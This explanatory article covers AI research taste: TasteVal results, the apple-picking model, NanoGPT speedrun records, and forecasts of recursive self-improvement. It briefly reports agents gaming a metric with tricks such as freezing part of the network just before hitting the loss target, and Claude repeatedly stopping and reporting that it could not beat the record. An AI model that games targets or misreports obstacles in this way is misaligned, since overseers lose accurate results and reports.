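Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 GPU hours, so a model can think longer to choose better experiments. Opus 5's compute multiplier was 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the highest.

The team then had Opus 5 keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version predicted specific scores before seeing the results, listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely. On six of the tasks, it was 1.38 times as efficient as Opus 5 at the highest normal setting and cost 53% more. The interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference to efficiency.

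More thinking helped much less in Wang and colleagues' study of experiment records, perhaps because predicting the result of a given change is a narrower task than planning a whole run.

Accurate predictions save compute because a Researcher that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. To test this, the team took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks and asked models to predict each validation score. The models could see the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the run with their scores. The team divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, so an error of 1 means the prediction was off by that average change.

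| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The run's last score | 0.608 |
| The run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| The best possible, given random variation | 0.211 |

To estimate the lowest possible error, the team ran 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. The true limit is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out any slight variation in how the Coder implements the same description. The models had closed about half the gap between the last-score guess and the limit. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, a trend that would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This slower improvement is weak evidence against a sudden gain in judgment in December 2025, though the two measures are too different to compare directly.

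### Hiding the score

Every TasteVal task gives the Researcher a clear validation score, which research at a large laboratory often lacks. The team also made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher could not see the validation data or the scores and did not know how the team calculated the scores. It knew only that the team would score its submissions.

Without the score, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts could see the score.

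Both models nearly always built their own evaluation. Opus 5 often used public data similar to what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly held back part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score badly. Choosing a measure is also part of research taste, and Zhao and colleagues' re-test of Transformer changes showed that a poor measure can mislead a team more than noise does.

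### One GPU and one experiment at a time

Each TasteVal run has a single GPU and runs one experiment at a time, so the 40 hours are serial compute. A 2x multiplier means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware, not with half as many GPUs. A Researcher with one GPU for 40 hours can learn from each experiment before choosing the next, but one with 40 GPUs for an hour has to choose all its experiments at the start. This may be why the parallel version of autoresearch needed more total GPU time to reach the same score.

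Large laboratories run many experiments in parallel, so their researchers need to be good at choosing experiments in batches. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier on parallel compute is probably growing faster than the multiplier on serial compute, which would make the true doubling time shorter than three months. They have not measured this, and choosing in batches might also hurt people's performance less than models'.

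They list other ways in which the tasks are easier than work at a large laboratory. An H100 is tiny compared with the clusters that train the largest models, so the test leaves out most of the judgment needed to predict whether a small result will hold at scale. Scoring a submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and there are no other researchers to coordinate with. The problem is always given, so the test covers experimental taste but not the choice of what to work on. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems, overall research taste is growing more slowly than the trend suggests.

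Other factors may make the models look worse than they are. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including GPU time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much, mostly in salary. The team also did little to optimise the instructions and tools, and the companies may not yet train their models specifically for experimental taste. But giving a model an expert's budget would not necessarily make it more compute-efficient. Running it 32 times and keeping the best result would use about 32 times as much GPU time. Spending the money on extra thinking would avoid that problem, but the evidence that this helps beyond the highest normal setting is uncertain.

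Separating the Researcher from the Coder could also have held the models back, since the Researcher never sees the code. To check, the team had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It scored 0.80x, versus 0.84x when it directed the Coder, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs, checked its score about half as often, and cost about half as much. It was also slightly more likely to chase validation noise.

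### Taste or metric optimisation

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures how well a model optimises a number rather than its taste. A Researcher with a clear score can make steady progress by adjusting settings and combining known methods, which is mostly what the models did. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #189*, summed up the result as AIs being good at "the type of research taste we can measure". Jaffe and Sherburn partly agree, describing progress on their tasks so far as "shallow and moderate optimization".

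Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related criticism of AI benchmarks in general. Tests that a program can mark automatically favour clear-cut tasks, so models look more capable on them than they are in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves finished models. These tasks involve a lot of implementation, so the figures are weak evidence about taste, but they show how much an agent's success can vary within one organisation.

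The experts had to optimise the same number under the same rules, though, and they also relied mostly on known methods. If this isn't taste, then experienced researchers didn't show much of it either. Optimising the number was also hard without judgment. A Researcher with 40 hours has time for only a few dozen experiments, and the models that mainly adjusted settings had the lowest multipliers.

A comparison with blind search would test the objection directly, but TasteVal compares models only with a crude starting solution and the experts. On the autoresearch task, the tuning program TPE tied with a strong agent. TPE could not write a filter for Zulu web pages, so it would probably do worse on tasks like the published example. But on a task where most of the gain comes from tuning, TPE might get close to the experts, so a high multiplier there would be weak evidence of taste.

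TasteVal measures taste in research that is easy to verify. Most small recipe changes fit this description, because a team can run them and compare the scores. The choice of recipe for a company's largest model is harder to verify, because some effects appear only at full size, where no team can afford 24 experiments, let alone repeats with new seeds.

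## Whether the easy improvements run out

In TasteVal, the best models matched experts using only known methods and combinations of them. How much more this approach can improve a recipe depends on how many such improvements remain. Each one found leaves one fewer to find, so an agent limited to simple changes could help a lot with a recipe that few people have worked on, but hardly at all with one that many people have.

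### The apple-picking model

Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, both at METR, turned this idea into a small mathematical model in April 2026. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree, with the easy ones near the ground. A person picks slowly but can reach every apple. An agent picks more apples per dollar but can reach only the lowest part of the tree, which holds a share *λ* of them. If people and agents pick at rates *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ, and a team spends *x*ₕ on people and *x*ₐ on agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

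*λ* × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

The *λ* term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the 1 − *λ* term counts the high apples, which only people can pick. Each further dollar buys a fixed share of the apples still within reach, so returns diminish for everyone.

Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the apples and picks ten times as fast per dollar as a person (*r*ₐ = 1 and *r*ₕ = 0.1).

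| Money spent | Apples picked by a person alone | Apples picked by an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 30.0% |

The agent is ahead until each has spent about 3.4 units and picked 29% of the apples. Another 3.4 units would then add one percentage point if spent on the agent and 20 if spent on a person. So one agent can be as useful as one person for a while, but two agents are not as useful as two people.

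The best plan is to start with the agent and switch to people once a dollar spent on either picks the same number of apples. Here that happens after 1.35 units, when the agent has picked 22% of the apples. A person would have needed 2.5 units to pick as many. After the switch, people make the same proportional progress per dollar as before the agent arrived. The agent therefore gives a one-time jump, and the next comes when a new model can reach higher. In the standard economic models, by contrast, better AI permanently speeds up research.

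Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than this, because companies release models often, people also use agents as assistants, and each human discovery gives agents new adjustments to find.

If an AI agent finds improvements to AI training, the next agent will be more capable and can find improvements that the current one can't. Whether this process sustains itself depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agent's ability. Suppose each added unit of capability leads to improvements that give the next agent a further half unit. The gains are then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and add up to only 2. If each added unit instead gives the next agent a further 1.2 units, the gains keep growing for as long as improvements remain that plentiful.

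Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to an algorithm that people had already optimised. They also give an estimate of about a month, which they say comes from "a very loose reading of the evidence". The estimates differ fourfold, but in both the agent's contribution is limited, and further improvement requires a stronger model or better tools.

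The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, and it assumes that making one improvement doesn't change how hard the others are to make. Cunningham and Shetty guess that the initial training of large models has relatively few easy improvements, because learning whether a change works at scale takes so much time and money.

### Shallow and deep changes in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a good place to test the model because every record is public, with its code. The 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. For an April 2026 note, a researcher at METR went through the records with the help of Claude Code and sorted them by how non-obvious the idea was:

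| Depth | What it means | Example from the speedrun |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Using a library or adjusting a setting | Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training |
| Moderate | Adapting a method in a way that takes expertise | Increasing the batch size in three phases during training |
| Deep | A new idea, or an unexpected use of one from another field | Looking up extra information for each pair of neighbouring tokens |
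| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | The Muon optimizer, later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 |

The depth of a change doesn't determine how much it speeds up training. One shallow record came from adopting FlexAttention, a newly released attention library, which made training 30% faster. Muon, the speedrun's best-known invention, cut the time by 21%.

Shallow and moderate records together made training about 21 times faster, and the deep records and breakthroughs made it about a further 1.5 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of speed counts equally, nearly 90% of the progress came from shallow and moderate changes.

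The sources of the ideas show a similar pattern:

| Where the idea came from | Combined speedup | Share of progress on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted, with significant changes | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | 14% |

So the human records are also largely recombinations of existing ideas, including some that count as inventions. The token-pair record, for instance, combines an idea from 2017 with one from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

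Inventions became more common over time, however. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Muon alone accounts for a factor of about 1.26, which leaves a factor of about 1.27 for the 19 or so later inventions, or a little over 1% each. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contributors had applied a long list of known techniques. It then fell by 20% in three months, and many of the changes responsible had not appeared anywhere else. It looks as though contributors had used up the easy improvements and went on to find harder ones.

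The official history credited four of the 77 records to AI agents, each together with a person. The four agents were:

- Hiverge, which improved how the processors share work and how layers pass information forward.
- Locus, which merged two GPU operations into one.
- Aster, which made the code read memory more efficiently.
- Station, which adjusted the learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

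METR classed all four records as imported or adapted, and none as deep or a breakthrough. This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because if a third of recent records are inventions, four chosen at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time. No one outside the four teams knows how much guidance people gave or how many attempts failed.

### What the next 1% costs

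In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare agents with people on such problems. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress. Below that budget the agent gives more improvement for the money, and above it the person does. In the apple-picking example, the expenditure horizon is 3.4 units.

Measuring it requires an estimate of what human progress costs. METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors about six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8%. A language model also estimated the hours spent on every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates matched the contributors' poorly (about seven hours for one 40-hour record), so the researchers scaled them up to agree with the contributors' total. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement,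 or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Before the 19th record, each 1% improvement cost about $200 in labour, mostly because contributors were importing ideas that other people had already paid to develop. The cost then stayed near $2,500 while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. So the easy improvements ran out, but the harder ones didn't become noticeably more expensive over that range. METR doubts that the cost would stay steady over a much wider range.

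The researchers then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, and up to five days to improve the record from March 2026. Each could use 32 H100 processors. The best results were:

- Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300.
- GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when the researchers repeated the runs, so their horizons were zero. The other two models had horizons of at least $600.

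At $2,500 per 1% improvement, a person would have matched Opus 4.8's improvement for about $3,750, well under the $10,000 limit. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which the researchers attributed partly to their own setup. They expected a more efficient setup to lower the cost but not to increase the largest improvement the agents found.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

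| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The lowest cost would make agents useful for only about the first hundred dollars, while the highest would make them competitive for roughly the whole run.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them, which accounted for only 50–60% of the speedup. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster data loading and Opus 4.8's shorter training schedule, but rejected tricks such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached the target, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings.

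METR concluded that agents working alone have had a minimal effect on progress in the speedrun so far. The starting record already included some changes by agents, which probably left fewer improvements for the models to find. The test also didn't cover people working with agents.

One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and one worked, a new attention mechanism that made training 3.1% faster. Karpathy's autoresearch had the same success rate of about 3%, but its agent's successes brought improvements of roughly 0.6% each. A single case from a different recipe can't establish much, but it does show that judgment can lead to larger successes as well as more of them. Both contributors spent only $3,000–4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

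### Newer models on an older recipe

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's test left out the newest models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested them on another version of the speedrun, in which contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible and may change only the optimizer and related settings.

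Prime Intellect's first attempt relied on running many experiments. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, that made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May, using about 14,000 GPU-hours. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. By August a person had claimed a record of 2,600 steps, a further 11% reduction.

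Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that August, tested 18 models without internet access, starting from an older recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The table shows how much of the gap between 3,290 and 2,600 steps some of them closed.

| Model | Best result, in steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
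| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Newer models got much further, as the apple-picking model predicts. But people had already got that far, and the models may have learned some of the ideas from papers in their training data. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, and the company continued only the best of several runs for each model, so the smaller gaps in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. On a similar test by the company Intology, which Prime Intellect cites, agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

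No model invented a fundamentally new method. Nearly all of them found the same winning ideas, but they differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, sometimes when their own bug had spoiled the run. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together. Kimi K3 removed two parts of the recipe that had helped set its previous record, because a later change had made them useless.

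A change can be useless at one point and helpful later because something else in the recipe has changed, which doesn't fit the assumption that improvements are independent of one another. An agent that keeps re-testing changes will therefore find easy improvements that weren't there before. The improvements it can find also depend partly on careful experimenting, which is part of taste but doesn't require original ideas.

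Some of the stalling also comes from agents giving up early. In his talk *the era of (auto) research* (2026), the Prime Intellect researcher Elie Bakouch said that Claude stopped every nine or ten hours, reported that it could not beat the record, and resumed only when he told it to continue. OpenAI's Codex agent hardly ever stopped.

### Looking for faster progress elsewhere

If running more experiments were enough, progress on heavily studied problems should have sped up once capable agents became available. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records, taking January 2026 as the point when an effect might appear. It found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on improvements to algorithms, which included the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest on CIFAR-10 images, a chess engine and two series on mathematical optimisation. The number of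 NanoGPT records credited to AI had risen to five, and progress in that contest had been regular since September 2025, possibly with undisclosed AI help. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek remarked on how little the speedrun had gained from the large amount of computing people had used on it.

By contrast, the discovery of security flaws in software sped up. The OpenSSL encryption library had six officially listed flaws in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, at least 18 of them found by AI. Results in mathematics probably also came faster, but METR found them hard to count.

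Possible explanations include heavier spending on the search for flaws, tasks that suit language models better, poor data, and companies keeping better algorithms secret. The apple-picking model suggests another. Each program is a separate tree, and many had never been thoroughly picked, whereas the speedrun is one tree that skilled people had worked on for two years. The flaws in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, fit this explanation. Of the 15 that showed a sign of AI involvement, 12 were low-severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

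### Whether volume is enough

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic made the best-known case that AI can improve itself without brilliant ideas. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that the field rarely depends on inventions like the Transformer. Researchers mostly take a working system, scale up the data or the compute, fix what breaks, and scale up again. Much of the remaining work is running variations of existing experiments, and AI can learn to choose the variations. Clark therefore expects even fairly uncreative systems to improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new insights would.

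He also points to Anthropic's test of how much its models can speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speedup rose from 2.9x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to reach 4x. But the agents start from code that nobody has optimised, so the test is weak evidence of what happens once the easy improvements run out.

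The speedrun's history supports Clark on one point, since shallow and moderate changes produced most of the gains, and small gains compound. For example, 69 successive cuts of 1% would halve the training time, and at $2,500 each they would cost about $170,000.

It is hard to get 69 such improvements from agents that stall. If each new generation of models cut the time by 1.5% and then stopped, as Opus 4.8 roughly did, halving the time would take 46 generations. Running more agents wouldn't help much if they all stalled at the same point. The newer models in METR's test kept improving, but their gains grew with the logarithm of spending, as the best of many random draws does when the distribution has a thin tail, so making more attempts is an expensive substitute for finding a better idea.

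Clark concedes part of this. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, he wrote that he was very confident about engineering but that there was little evidence for insights that change a whole field. In the essay, he also called it a mildly discouraging sign that in ten years nothing more impressive had replaced Move 37, a surprising play by the Go program AlphaGo. Rare insights may also matter out of proportion to their number. METR cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that found the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer.

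His strongest argument is that scaling up creates new improvements to find, which the speedrun can't test because its rules fix the hardware and the target. When a company trains a model ten times larger, parts of the recipe that worked before stop working, and nobody has yet done the work of fixing them. HybridNorm, which helped a 1.2-billion-parameter model but broke down in a 3-billion-parameter one, is a small example. Many of these new improvements may be easy to find, but they appear only in large runs, where agents would get far fewer trials.

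## What research taste does to forecasts of AI progress

Large training runs use so much compute that a company can try only a few, however many agents it has to write the code. Anyone forecasting how fast AI could improve itself therefore has to estimate how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow that improvement, and how much choosing better experiments could make up for the shortage.

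### When faster coding stops helping

Suppose a researcher spends half a day coding an experiment that then runs for a day and a half. An agent that writes the code instantly shortens the cycle from two days to one and a half, so the researcher works a third faster. A better coding agent can't shorten it further, because only the run is left. The researcher could run several experiments at once, but that takes more processors. This is the compute-bottleneck argument, and it gets stronger if good ideas become rarer, because each gain then takes more runs than the last.

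Choosing better experiments is one way around the bottleneck. A team that raises its hit rate from 3% to 15% finds five times as many improvements in the same number of runs, regardless of who writes the code.

Economists describe bottlenecks with the CES production function (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Applied to AI research, it combines compute *K* with cognitive labour *L*, meaning all the thinking and coding that people and AI do, to give the pace of progress *Y*:

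Y = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well labour and compute can replace each other. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and adding labour to a fixed amount of compute raises the pace only up to a ceiling. If ρ is above zero, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. At zero, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows the pace of progress when compute stays at 1.

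| Cognitive labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

A thousand times as much labour makes progress less than five times as fast if the inputs are complements (ρ = −0.4), but 266 times as fast if they are substitutes (ρ = 0.5).

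### Tom Davidson against the ceiling

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that the ceiling is probably low. They cited an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that AI progress driven by software alone would soon stall. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that factories are a poor guide to AI research. He argued that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while the forecast involves changes by factors of thousands. The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster.

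Davidson's most interesting point is that experiments are the scarce input, and that a laboratory needs compute only to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't reduce the compute these need. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. That is a fair point, but total compute grew enormously over the same decade, so this history gives little evidence of what would happen on fixed hardware.

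He also finds the ceilings implausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited cognitive labour, he doubts that the maximum speed is below ten times today's, which would rule out a ρ below about −0.3. His best guess is between −0.2 and 0, a range in which he thinks the bottleneck would matter little at first. In the table, though, the speeds for those two values already differ threefold at a thousand times today's labour. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, defining it as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

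One reader objected to the formula by applying it to a world with today's compute but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. With a ρ of −0.4, the formula implies that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make his work only a few times faster, yet today's companies, with ordinary people, are much faster than that. The maximum speedup depends on the starting point assumed in the calculation, and nobody knows whether laboratories are now short of compute, labour, or neither.

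Measurements haven't settled how easily research labour can substitute for compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an earlier attempt by two of the co-authors as inconclusive. That attempt looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and compute as prices changed. Labour and compute looked like strong substitutes when the input was raw compute, but almost perfect complements when the input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

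Much of what Davidson expects from abundant cognitive labour is what researchers call taste, including designing better experiments, stopping bad ones early, and learning from smaller runs. In the formula, all of this counts as labour replacing compute, which may be why it is so hard to estimate a single ρ for all research.

### The condition for a taste-only singularity

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats research taste separately from coding. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides future AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a company. In the second, its research taste comes to match that of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without people. The group expects improvements in coding to matter less and less, because the company will run short of compute for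 experiments, and expects any software intelligence explosion to come mainly from taste.

The core of the model takes four steps.

1. Research effort is taste, *T*, multiplied by experiment throughput, *X*. Throughput comes from a CES function of coding labour and compute, with a ρ of about −0.155, so the two are mild complements.
2. Software efficiency, *S*, measures how much a company gets out of its training compute. It grows at the rate S^(1−β) × T × X. The number β says how quickly ideas get harder to find.
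3. Effective compute, *E*, is training compute multiplied by *S*. Taste grows in proportion to E^m, so *m* is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once.
4. With hardware and throughput fixed, *E* changes only with *S*, and taste is therefore proportional to S^m.

Putting the fourth step into the second gives

rate of increase of S ∝ S^(1−β+m)

Dividing by *S* turns this into a percentage growth rate:

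growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

If *m* is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The paper calls this a taste-only singularity because it requires no better coding or additional compute. If *m* is less than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

For example, suppose β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. Without improvement in taste, the growth rate would fall by 29% with each doubling. If *m* is also 0.5, improving taste exactly offsets this slowdown, and ten doublings take ten years. They take less than six years if *m* is 0.7 and about twenty if it is 0.3. So a modest difference in *m*, which nobody has measured inside a laboratory, changes the forecast a great deal.

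### How the forecasters chose the numbers

To set *m*, the forecasters started with differences between people. They gave the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and one at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, meaning that the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. They then assumed that an AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations on this human scale each time effective compute doubles. Because each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5, this assumption gives the power law in the third step. They chose the number of standard deviations per doubling by judgment, based on how quickly AI has improved on other measures. They acknowledge that only some of the model's values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

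With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, 38% of simulations had a taste-only singularity. Many of the others still reached superintelligence quickly. Overall, 26% of his simulations went from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% did so within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% for his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and production, and partly because laboratories with abundant labour could move to research that needs less compute. All these figures date from around the model's release in December 2025.

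The power law is least reliable far above human level, where the model depends on it most. At nine standard deviations above the median, it gives a taste of about 45. If 3% of experiments succeed, perfect foresight would make each experiment only 33 times as productive, so reaching 45 would also require larger gains per success. The model includes limits on taste, but nobody has evidence about where they lie.

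A second difficulty is that taste, as described earlier, is a stock of knowledge that grows with experiments and goes stale as the field moves. In a taste-only singularity, the number of experiments stays fixed while software changes ever faster, so this knowledge should go stale ever faster too. The model leaves this out because it makes taste depend only on effective compute. A more capable AI may learn more from each experiment, which would help, but how much is an open question.

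*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from Forethought, a research group that Davidson works with, gives a similar condition without singling out taste. Progress accelerates if a number called *r* is above 1, where *r* combines the rate at which improvements get harder to find with the losses from having many researchers work in parallel. Estimates of *r* run from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance of acceleration.

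Taste matters less to forecasts of the years before full automation. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and finds its conclusions fairly robust. At current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, it forecasts that AI will raise research output 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, even without full automation. Raising β was one of the two changes that delayed its forecast most.

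### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues give a less detailed analysis of a related question: when would AI speed up its own development without any growth in staff or hardware? They multiply three numbers and check whether the product is greater than 1.

- **The return to research** is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and compute, so they set this to 1.
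- **The effect of efficiency on capability** is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or 15 points for a tenfold gain.
- **The effect of capability on research** is how much one more ECI point increases research effort. This is the number nobody knows.

The product exceeds 1 if the third number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.154. For that to happen, a model one ECI point better than the last would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

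To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI coding tools. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think even that is too high, because people tend to overestimate the benefit. Meeting the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

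A feedback loop at 9% still amplifies improvements in algorithms. By the same arithmetic, an initial improvement leads to another a little over half its size, then to one about a third the size of the original, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.3 times the original gain.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first number, however. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and putting each into their formula, with research inputs still tripling every year, moves the threshold a long way:

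| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5x (initial training, small models) | 0.42 |
| 2.5x (initial training, largest models) | 0.18 |
| 3x (the value they use) | 0.154 |
| 3.5x (all stages of training) | 0.13 |
| 10x (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 0.07 |

With the last estimate, 9% would be enough. Research inputs have probably also grown faster lately, which would push the threshold back up, but the table gives little basis for confidence either way.

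An average over 16 points can also hide a change within them. If researchers got the whole fourfold gain from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, already above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Both this calculation and the AI Futures Model treat better software as equivalent to more training compute, which may be wrong. The largest efficiency gains seem to have come from ideas that help most at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless until a company has the compute to exploit them, so AI researchers could make major discoveries on fixed hardware and see little improvement in the models. But researchers may have looked for ideas that suit large models because models were growing. In that case, they might find other kinds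 of ideas if hardware stood still.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into both models

Before TasteVal, nobody had directly measured how fast AI's experimental taste was improving, so forecasters had to guess. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measurement into both models. On their tasks, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, while the parameters that AI Futures Model co-author Daniel Kokotajlo used in August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points.

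Replacing his figure with theirs raised the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts".

A rough conversion shows why the substitution has such a large effect. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, one doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Dividing 4.5 by the number of points per doubling of taste gives *m*:

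| Source of the rate | ECI points per doubling of taste | Implied *m* |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, before December 2025 | 15.7 | 0.29 |
| Kokotajlo's parameters | about 8 | 0.56 |
| TasteVal, since December 2025 | 4.6 (3.1 to 8.8) | 0.98 (0.51 to 1.45) |

These values are only indicative because the AI Futures Model may convert compute into ECI points differently. They do show that TasteVal's interval includes Kokotajlo's guess, so the new measurement suggests a higher *m* but can't yet rule out the value it replaced.

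The 88% figure also depends on the recent trend continuing. If the older rate returned, *m* would be about half of Kokotajlo's value, and a taste-only singularity would be much less likely than in his simulations. At least part of the recent speedup may come from the shape of the score curves in TasteVal, since final scores did not accelerate. Most of the measured improvement took place below human level, where a company gains little from it because its best people can choose the experiments instead. The forecast requires taste to keep doubling well above human level, and only Opus 5.5 is clearly there.

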